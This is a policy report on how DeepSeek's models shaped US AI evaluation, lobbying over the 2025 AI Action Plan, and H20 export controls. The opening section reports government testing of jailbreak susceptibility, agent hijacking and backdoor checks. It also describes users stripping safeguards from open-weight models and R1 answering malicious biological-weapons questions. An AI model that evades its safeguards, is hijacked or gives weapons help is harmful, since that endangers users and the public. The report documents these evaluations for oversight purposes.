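Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it could have done so only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. The closed models run on their owners' servers, where the companies can add filters to catch what a model misses. Some of the gap may therefore come from the hosted service rather than the model itself.

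Hartford argued that open models have weaker safeguards in general, and asked why CAISI had left out Llama and the French company Mistral's models. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which he called "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without giving figures. If gpt-oss was among the models behind the 5–12% range, his claim does not fit the results. Testing more open models would still have shown whether DeepSeek was unusual or typical. Jailbreak scores also matter less for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, as Hartford does when he produces "uncensored" versions. In July 2026, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST acknowledged that users can do this.

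#### Chinese state narratives

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong's figures show that the ratio depends on the language. In Chinese, 12% of V3.1's answers contained such narratives, at least four times the American share. In English, 5% did, which was about twice the American share, a difference of two or three percentage points. The Select Committee's 85% is not comparable because it measured refusals rather than false or misleading statements.

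American models have a milder form of the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. He also cites a study in *Nature* that traced such effects to Chinese state media in training data. Hartford likewise attributed DeepSeek's answers to Chinese training data and censorship law, and complained that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. Including that test would have made for a fairer study of political bias, but the administration had asked specifically about foreign influence. CAISI's later reports separate results by language more clearly. According to NIST, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

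#### Adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and NIST credited R1 with spreading Chinese models in general. NIST's summary nevertheless lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. That claim was doubtful for open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison.

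### Political assignment or safety testing?

Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Its politics were open, since Trump's plan had ordered the work and Lutnick thanked him for it in the announcement, which declared that "American AI dominates". Hansen (2025) noted that CAISI left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have made the American side look worse. Outsiders also could not repeat the part of the work that used private benchmarks, though evaluators have a good reason to keep some questions secret, because developers can otherwise train their models on the answers.

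Political direction determined which country's models CAISI studied and how Lutnick described the results, but it did not make the measurements wrong. The hijacking test came from the old institute and measured a danger to anyone who builds an agent on these models. CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models were also not written to flatter American companies. In May 2026 NIST called DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model to date, and in July CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only in February. Also in July, CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), which would have been unlikely to work with an office that only produced propaganda.

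The more serious weakness was CAISI's dependence on the White House. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the unit as national security concerns about AI grew. Lutnick had left CAISI with voluntary agreements and no power over releases, so it had little protection if the administration disliked its findings.

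## How AI companies used DeepSeek in lobbying for the AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, ten days after Nvidia's shares fell, the White House asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. The timing let companies present long-standing requests as answers to DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) all did so, though some of their requests contradicted each other.

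### The request for comments

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited responses of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Responses could cover any AI topic, and the foundation suggested about 20, including chips, energy, open-source development, intellectual property and export controls. The notice mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek. But the foundation made clear which answers would be welcome by writing that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies and that Biden's revoked order had held them back in this way.

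The final count was 10,068 responses after staff removed duplicates, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The White House (2025) published them in April. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* found five themes common to organisations' submissions: export controls and infrastructure, regulation, ethical development, safety and security, and intellectual property. Just Security found that the submissions it reviewed converged on many of the same subjects, and on federal laws that would override state ones. Both reviews concentrate on organisations, so they do not show what individual respondents wanted.

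### OpenAI: state laws, copyright and Chinese models

OpenAI relied on DeepSeek in its lobbying more than the other large developers did. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", but cited the model as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared the risk of building on its models to that of relying on Huawei.

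OpenAI's submission contains little evidence that the Chinese state controls DeepSeek. It pointed to Chinese laws that oblige companies to hand over user data, but those laws apply to every company in China. The Select Committee investigated more thoroughly a month later, and the money it traced came from High-Flyer. OpenAI also wrote that users give up their privacy in exchange for the free model, which is true of the app but not of the downloaded weights.

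OpenAI's first request was for relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that such laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and in return receive protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. It cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill in September 2024. Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) notes that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems was not due to take effect until 2026. DeepSeek had therefore caught up while American laboratories faced almost no state rules on frontier models. R1 could support a weaker claim, that any future slowdown would do more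 harm now that a rival was close.

OpenAI's second request was for the government to defend its view that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all data freely and American ones could not. It cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was insecure.

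DeepSeek is a poor example for this argument. The company trained V3 on about as much text as Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, so it did not catch up by collecting far more. R1's reasoning ability came mainly from training on problems with checkable answers. American companies could also pay for the data rather than lose it. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, made that point in their own submission, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

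OpenAI's request about banning Chinese models attracted the most attention, but it was narrower than the press reported. It appears in a list of possible security rules for data centres in allied countries. Those rules would bar the data centres from using Chinese equipment, or Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks such as theft of intellectual property. OpenAI did not propose a general ban for American users, although SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that it had asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

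Most of these ideas were older than R1. OpenAI acknowledged that they came from its *Economic Blueprint*, apart from the copyright section, which updated that document. It had first published the blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. The copyright argument was older still. OpenAI had been defending itself against a lawsuit from The New York Times since December 2023. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, concluded that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had already been lobbying for.

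### Anthropic: biological weapons and chips

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission a week before OpenAI and drew nearly the opposite lesson from R1. When its researchers asked R1 about biological weapons, the model answered most of the questions, even those with obviously malicious wording. Anthropic wrote that R1 showed no abilities that mattered directly for national security, but that the government needed to be able to test future models quickly, whether they came from China or America.

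It therefore asked Trump to keep the AI Safety Institute and have NIST develop tests with the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. It also said the government should require companies to test their models if evidence of critical risks emerged. OpenAI had asked only for a voluntary scheme.

On chips, Anthropic wanted controls on the H20, stricter agreements with countries where smuggling was likely, and more money for BIS. Biden's diffusion rule let a buyer in most countries order about 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. One such order would have supplied more than four-fifths as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Anthropic did not make this comparison, but it supports a lower limit better than R1's answers on biology do.

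Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Select Committee a fuller account of the tests in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), with results for both R1 and the May update, R1-0528. He judged that each model was about six months behind the American frontier when it was released.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, score out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
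| Median speed-up when improving the training of another model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Opus 4) |
| Refusals on 24 expert questions about biological weapons | not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) |

The risk from a model depends on the information it can provide as well as the requests it refuses. R1-0528 refused less often than Claude but scored about a quarter as high as Sonnet 4 on the pathogen tests. The exception was the hardest set of questions in one biological weapons test, where the R1 models outscored the latest Claude models and both companies' models outscored human experts. Claude also refused less often than the committee assumed. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, wrote that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the Claude models had answered about half of the 24 requests.

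Stevens made that remark in a question that Clark answered in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, sent on 10 September, Clark (2025) wrote that the R1 models created no "materially new national security risks" and that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. He asked Congress to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and to fund BIS properly, and he opposed the government's recent decision to license the H20 for sale to China. He argued that the controls were working because DeepSeek had released no major model since R1. He did not mention V3.1, which DeepSeek had published in August.

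Anthropic had a commercial interest, but its test results support a modest version of its argument. A model with few safeguards and limited knowledge does little harm, but once people have downloaded a more capable successor, nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic had asked for testing and stronger controls before January 2025, so it needed R1 only as an example.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and the investors

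Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) never names DeepSeek and mentions China only in a passage on patents. Yet Google asked for the two things OpenAI had justified with DeepSeek: a federal law to override state rules on frontier models and legal protection for training on copyrighted work. It also wanted NIST to develop voluntary tests for biological and cyber risks, much as Anthropic did. A company could evidently justify all three requests without R1. Google also asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models, a request that protected Google more directly.

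Meta used DeepSeek to defend open-weight models. In a passage quoted by Platformer, it wrote that export controls on such models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. Anthropic had also cited DeepSeek, but to support export limits on "certain model weights". Meta's argument has some force, because American limits would not have removed R1 from the internet. But Platformer points out that Meta did not mention that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build military applications. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, although a president cannot settle that question for the courts.

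Nvidia lobbied mainly against the diffusion rule. In its January statement opposing the rule, the company praised Washington for not interfering in the design and sale of mainstream computers and software, and credited Trump's first term with laying the foundation of American strength in AI. After the Commerce Department announced in May that it would scrap the rule, Nvidia welcomed Trump's "leadership and new direction on AI policy" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

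The investment firm a16z wanted federal rules in place of state ones. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, told Marketplace on the day the White House published its request that DeepSeek's release was "a Sputnik moment" and that a patchwork of state laws would get in the way. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that R1 showed what happens when a country fails to "prioritize competitiveness", but they did not explain which American policy had let DeepSeek catch up. They asked Washington to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, support open-source models and confirm that copyright law allows training.

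Civil society groups raised different concerns. New America, a think tank, argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that trust depends on progress in making systems safe, effective and fair. It defended much of Biden's revoked order for that reason. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, objected in *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* that the government was treating the protection of dominant technology companies as innovation. The think tank IFP (2025) asked for American leadership in open-source AI together with government testing and better enforcement of chip controls, so Meta's main request was compatible with most of Anthropic's.

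Platformer also reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. OpenAI used it three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Even an accurate count would be a weak measure of how much the companies addressed safety, since Google proposed tests for biological risks under the heading of national security.

### What the plan contained

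The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), refers repeatedly to China but does not name DeepSeek.

| Request | Who made it | In the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | new exemptions from environmental review, use of federal land | adopted |
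| More AI in federal agencies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | access to language models for staff who could benefit | adopted |
| Federal tests for national security risks | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | CAISI to test frontier models with their developers | adopted, as a voluntary scheme |
| Checks on foreign models | OpenAI, Anthropic | CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and backdoors | adopted |
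| No export limits on open-weight models | Meta | encouragement of open models, no new limits | adopted |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, a16z | pressure through federal funding | partly adopted |
| Stronger enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic | location checks on chips, more monitoring abroad | partly adopted |
| Exclusion of Chinese technology from data centres | OpenAI, for allied countries | American data centres to avoid adversaries' technology | partly adopted |
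| No liability for customers' misuse | Google | review of earlier consumer protection cases | partly adopted |
| Legal protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | nothing | ignored |
| Controls on the H20 | Anthropic | nothing | ignored |
| A stronger diffusion rule | Anthropic | nothing | ignored |

The plan adopted some of the companies' requests without their most demanding parts. Anthropic wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, but the plan sets no such target. It also omits the mandatory testing that Anthropic thought might become necessary. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* explains that the White House told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden. That falls well short of the immunity from liability that Google sought.

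The Action Plan did not address copyright, which was the companies' clearest defeat because four of them had made the same request. Trump supported them in his speech that day, saying that nobody could run a successful AI programme if it had to pay for every article or book. He offered no order or bill to put this into effect, and the question stayed with the courts.

The companies had asked for incompatible chip policies. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three groups of countries and move more countries into the least restricted group, while Google thought the rule placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. On 29 April, Anthropic repeated its support for the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), eight days before the Commerce Department announced the rule's end. Officials called the rule "overly complex" and bureaucratic.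 Nvidia, which had also taken a position, got most of what it wanted.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

OpenAI had noted in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, and Congress tried to do so before the plan came out. On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing new federal broadband money if they enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

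In the plan, the White House then told agencies to steer federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* describes this funding condition as one of two main ways to restrain the states. The other was a request that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfered with its powers, and neither step cancelled a state law.

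Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, through the yearly defence bill, and failed. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter of opposition written by a South Carolina Republican, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state had a right to its own AI protections. In September, Newsom had signed a California law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports.

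On 11 December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. An order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress to act. The Free State Foundation (2026) reports, with approval, that on 20 March 2026 the administration sent Congress seven recommendations, including replacing state laws that "impose undue burdens" with a national standard.

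The companies' most vivid argument for overriding state laws came from DeepSeek, but it did not persuade even the senators who worried most about China. Many Republicans cared more about states' rights, or about protecting children and artists, than about the possibility that state laws might slow American labs.

### Whether the lobbying worked

The companies were pleased with the plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many recommendations reflected its submission, but it still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI (2025) thanked the White House science office in October for consulting the industry. Meta's Joel Kaplan called the plan "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. The plan had more than 90 recommendations, so companies that disagreed about model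 weights and chips could all find something to praise, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of influence.

A match between a company's request and the plan is evidence of influence only if the plan would probably have been different without the request. If, for example, there was already a 95% chance that Trump would speed up data centre permits, a request could have raised that chance by at most five points, so its success would be almost no evidence of influence. The same applies to light regulation, which Trump had promised in his campaign and ordered in January. Companies also adapted their requests to him. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting his January order, and Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle".

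Wikiwand's *AI Action Plan*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, names Dean Ball as the plan's primary staff drafter. Ball already thought state rules on frontier models were a bad idea, so OpenAI did not need to persuade him. He had criticised SB 1047 as a think tank researcher in 2024, and he started at the White House in April 2025, after the deadline for comments.

A more unusual request is better evidence that lobbying influenced policy. In March OpenAI suggested making the AI Safety Institute the single point of contact between AI companies and the government. The institute would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Lutnick's June mandate for CAISI closely matched this proposal, including the search for backdoors and malign influence, and also made the centre the industry's main point of contact. A general dislike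 of regulation would not explain this combination of tasks or some of the shared wording. OpenAI may have influenced the mandate, although officials could also have discussed the idea with companies before March. If OpenAI did influence it, DeepSeek affected policy indirectly by giving the company a reason to propose tests of foreign models.

Published comments also show only part of the lobbying. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called a16z first when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, whose author helped write the research institute Ai2's submission, mentions private discussions with White House staff. Such access could have mattered more than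 any of the 10,068 published comments, and it leaves little public evidence of whether DeepSeek came up.

DeepSeek most plausibly changed minds on open-weight models, which the plan supports. Semafor reports that American startups' use of DeepSeek's model had disturbed US officials. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that many other respondents had praised open-source AI. Meta had argued for open models long before R1, but it could now point to a Chinese model that American companies were already using.

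## The H20 chip: restriction, reversal and the revenue share, 2025

When R1 came out, the H20 was the best AI chip that Nvidia could sell to China without an export licence. Anthropic asked the White House to control it in March 2025. The Trump administration restricted the chip and then reversed the restriction, and the AI Action Plan released in July did not include the control Anthropic had requested. In August the administration asked for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip and Nvidia sold almost none. Legislators cited DeepSeek as a reason to stop the sales, and demand for DeepSeek's models was also driving those sales.

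### How the H20 escaped the 2023 limits

Under its October 2023 rule, BIS judges a data centre chip by two numbers:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Using eight-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the length, which gives the same score. Nvidia built the H20 on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The thresholds, most of which Export Compliance Daily sets out, catch a chip that meets any one of three conditions:

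| Condition for needing a licence | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|
| performance of 4,800 or more | it scores 2,368 |
| performance of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | its performance is 32 points too low |
| performance of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | its density is about 2.9 |

A version only 1.4% faster would have needed a licence, as would an equally fast chip smaller than 740 square millimetres.

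CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 the full-speed links that the H800 lacked.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Link speed, gigabytes a second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |

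Neither of the two numbers measures memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model, because the chip has to read the model's active parameters again for each token it writes. If each token requires reading 40 gigabytes, an H20 can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user and an H100 about 84, although the H100 calculates more than six times as fast. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives the H20 an advantage of about 20%, with 25% less delay between tokens, when a chip serves few users at once. A provider with many users can use each read for all of them, which makes the H100's faster arithmetic matter more.

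The H20's extra memory also suited DeepSeek's models. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough for V3's 671 billion parameters at eight bits each, while one with eight H100s has only 640.

Reasoning models such as R1 made these strengths more valuable, because both using and training them involve generating far more tokens. A chip that runs models well could therefore also help train them, which BIS had not planned for in 2023.

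### The letter of 29 January 2025

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the Select Committee asked for controls on the H20 in a letter to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They wrote that DeepSeek's new model had made "extensive use" of the chip. They also asked for limits on other chips used to run models, and for strict licensing for countries such as Singapore, where Nvidia had booked 22% of a quarter's revenue although most of the goods went elsewhere. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published the letter on 30 January.

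The two legislators' claim about the H20 does not match DeepSeek's own account that it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s. One paragraph later, the legislators themselves cited the V3 report for "extensive use" of the H800. For the H20, they cited an essay by AI policy researchers Heim and Huang, which was also published on ChinaTalk. Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to call the controls ineffective, because real restrictions had begun only in October 2023.

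University of Virginia researchers calculated in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* that H800s could have delivered the reported efficiency, but they could not confirm DeepSeek's claim to have used them. DeepSeek may well have used H20s to serve its customers, since Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 30,000. The letter was probably wrong about how DeepSeek trained its models, but right that the H20 was a good chip for running them.

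The White House was already considering H20 limits by 29 January, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*, so the letter did not introduce the idea. Trump had ordered a general review of export controls on 20 January, before the selloff. In February, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also urged Washington to restrict chips for running models, including the H20.

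### The April restriction

DeepSeek's clearest connection to the H20 was the demand its models created for the chip. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised their H20 orders because their customers wanted DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the pending orders at $16 billion in April. At about $12,000 a chip, that came to 1.3 million, more H20s than China already had.

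IFP argued that these sales would probably break an existing rule. The rule bars exporters from shipping even uncontrolled chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", defined as a system that can do at least 200,000 trillion single-precision (32-bit) operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily into the space. To comply, the buyers would have had to split their chips among roughly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do because it would be too inefficient.

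The calculation depends on what counts as single precision. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened format that chips process faster than full 32-bit numbers. At the full 32-bit speed, the limit is about 4,500 chips and the orders would fill nearly 300 clusters, so the argument about the pending sales still holds. IFP's further claim that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the rule is much weaker, because 2,048 H800s are about five times over the limit in TF32 but about a third under it at full 32-bit precision.

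On 9 April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer there or divert it to one. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials thus brought back a test of link speed and added one of memory bandwidth, but they did so by notifying a company instead of publishing a general rule.

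IFP's analysis and the Select Committee's April report both came out after 9 April, so neither prompted this decision. The timing also counts against a simple explanation based on corporate influence, because the decision came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited the White House in late January (Fortune, 2025) and had recently attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. According to Data Center Dynamics, some reports claimed that the administration had dropped the planned restriction after the dinner.

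Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and on supplies it had promised to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. The company had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a buyer outside China.

### The end of the diffusion rule

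On 7 May the Commerce Department announced that it would end a separate control, Biden's diffusion rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The change did not affect the H20, which fell below the rule's performance thresholds. It also did not open the Chinese market to stronger chips, because the older restrictions on China remained.

DeepSeek is a poor explanation for this decision. People who cited the company to argue for tighter controls wanted more supervision of third countries, but scrapping the rule meant less supervision. Nvidia and the American cloud companies had complained that the rule was burdensome. Trump was also touring the Gulf that week to promote large AI investments, and the rule would have capped chip exports to the countries he was visiting. Commerce promised a replacement, but six months later Nvidia (2025) still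 described its scope and timing as uncertain.

### The July reversal

Huang argued publicly over the following weeks that Chinese developers should build on American technology. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales and that officials had assured it of licences. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the change. Saleem writes in *House CCP Committee's Chair* that Sacks saw the H20 as a way to hold back Huawei, which was improving its own AI chips, and that he hinted the decision was part of the bargaining in trade talks with China.

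Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal more directly to rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. China, which dominates their production, had restricted exports of several of them on 4 April in response to Trump's tariffs, and American manufacturers soon ran short. In June the two governments agreed in London on a framework to resume shipments.

Moolenaar objected at once, saying the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek". He cited his committee's investigation as proof, but the committee had not shown what DeepSeek used its H20s for. The administration went ahead despite his objection.

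### The 15% deal

Nvidia still had no licences when Huang met Trump in early August. On 10 August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China to secure the licences. Trump confirmed the deal the next day. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) reported him saying that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

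Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had its equivalent. If he was right, the April restriction had served little purpose. But the officials who imposed it were concerned that the chips could be used in supercomputers, and a payment to the Treasury did not address that concern.

#### Was any money paid?

Nvidia sold too few H20s to owe the government much. When the deal became public, the company said it had not shipped an H20 to China "for months" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia to 'follow the rules' after US government says it will take*). In late August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said it could sell $2–5 billion of the chips that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. The government's 15% share would then have been $300–750 million. Sales under the licences were about $50 million by late 2025 and about $60 million in the end, according to Nvidia's annual report for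 the year to January 2026, which puts 15% at about $9 million.

Nvidia probably did not pay even this. In an August filing, the company wrote that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it (Nvidia, 2025). Its autumn filing described the expectation as "15% or more", and there was still no regulation. Neither filing reports a payment. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit* adds that Nvidia thought it might be able to export without paying if the government never put the charge into law. The filings do not cover AMD, so they do not show whether it paid anything.

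The missing regulation was one obstacle to sales. Nvidia's second quarter ended on 27 July, before the company had either the licences or the deal, so the missing regulation does not explain the lack of H20 shipments to China that quarter, though Egypt Independent blames it. Beijing was the more lasting obstacle. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By late August, Beijing was reportedly urging companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia modestly beats expectations, launches US$60b buyback, shares fall*.

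### The legal objections

Critics of the deal cited the Constitution and the export control statute. The Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Courts have applied it broadly. They struck down a harbour maintenance tax and a tax on coal as applied to exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Clause* (2012), and the Supreme Court rejected taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargo. A general tax may still fall on exporters, which is why Nvidia owes income tax on its foreign sales, but it would have owed the 15% only on licensed exports to China. The Tax Policy Center called the arrangement an export tax in effect, and suggested that neither side called it that partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional.

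The government could have argued, perhaps successfully, that H20s sold to China were not exported "from any State", because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and they could go to China without entering the United States. It would have had more trouble defending the 15% as a user fee, a charge for a government service. Such a fee has to roughly match the exporter's use of the service, and reviewing a licence for a $1 billion order does not cost a thousand times as much as reviewing one for a $1 million order.

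The statutory objection applies whatever route the chips take. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Officials could reply that they wanted a share of later sales, not a fee for handling an application, or that Nvidia had agreed voluntarily. Trump's statement that he had asked for the money "because I'm giving you a release" weakens both replies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees, so the outcome of a lawsuit would have been hard to predict.

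A lawsuit was unlikely because the companies with the clearest right to sue also wanted the licences. If Nvidia had won, the government could have refused to let it sell at all. The Congressional Research Service raises this problem in its analysis of the later H200 sales, for which the administration collected its share as an import tariff instead. In November 2025 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to ban revenue shares for export licences and refund any money already collected. The bill had not advanced past introduction, according to congress.wiki (2025).

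### Should the United States have sold the H20?

Huang and Sacks wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips must rework it to run on Huawei's, so each Chinese company that stays with Nvidia deprives Huawei of a customer whose money and experience would help it improve. Sales also help fund American research, and Brookings had warned in January that broad controls would make American companies lose business abroad.

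The revenue argument was weak in Nvidia's case. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the restriction, but its total revenue rose by 6%. Other customers were buying nearly everything it could make. IFP argued that each H20 took up factory capacity that could have produced better chips for American buyers. That was a good reason not to make more H20s, but it did not apply to those already in Nvidia's warehouses.

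The potential sales were large from a security standpoint. At $12,000 a chip, the $2–5 billion of sales that Kress thought possible in one quarter would have amounted to about 170,000 to 420,000 H20s, three to eight times Patel and colleagues' estimate of DeepSeek's entire Hopper supply. These chips would have let Chinese companies serve more users and run more of the training that reasoning models need.

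Whether China could have got equivalent chips at home matters to both sides of the argument. Saleem reports that Huawei's 910C was considered on a par with the H100. IFP put it at about 60% of the H100's speed for running models and expected Huawei to have parts for only about a million, many of them from TSMC chips it had bought through shell companies. If Huawei could have supplied good chips in large numbers, selling the H20 would have done little harm but also created little dependence, because buyers could have switched. If Huawei's chips were worse and scarce, China would have depended on the H20 because it added so much computing power. Dependence also takes effect slowly, and Beijing can end it when it chooses, whereas China can use the computing power as soon as the chips arrive.

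Beijing's response supports part of Sacks's theory. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying useful chips, presumably because it wanted them to buy from domestic suppliers, and it may have feared the dependence Sacks hoped for. But the response also showed that he could not count on that dependence, because Beijing could limit purchases whatever Washington allowed.

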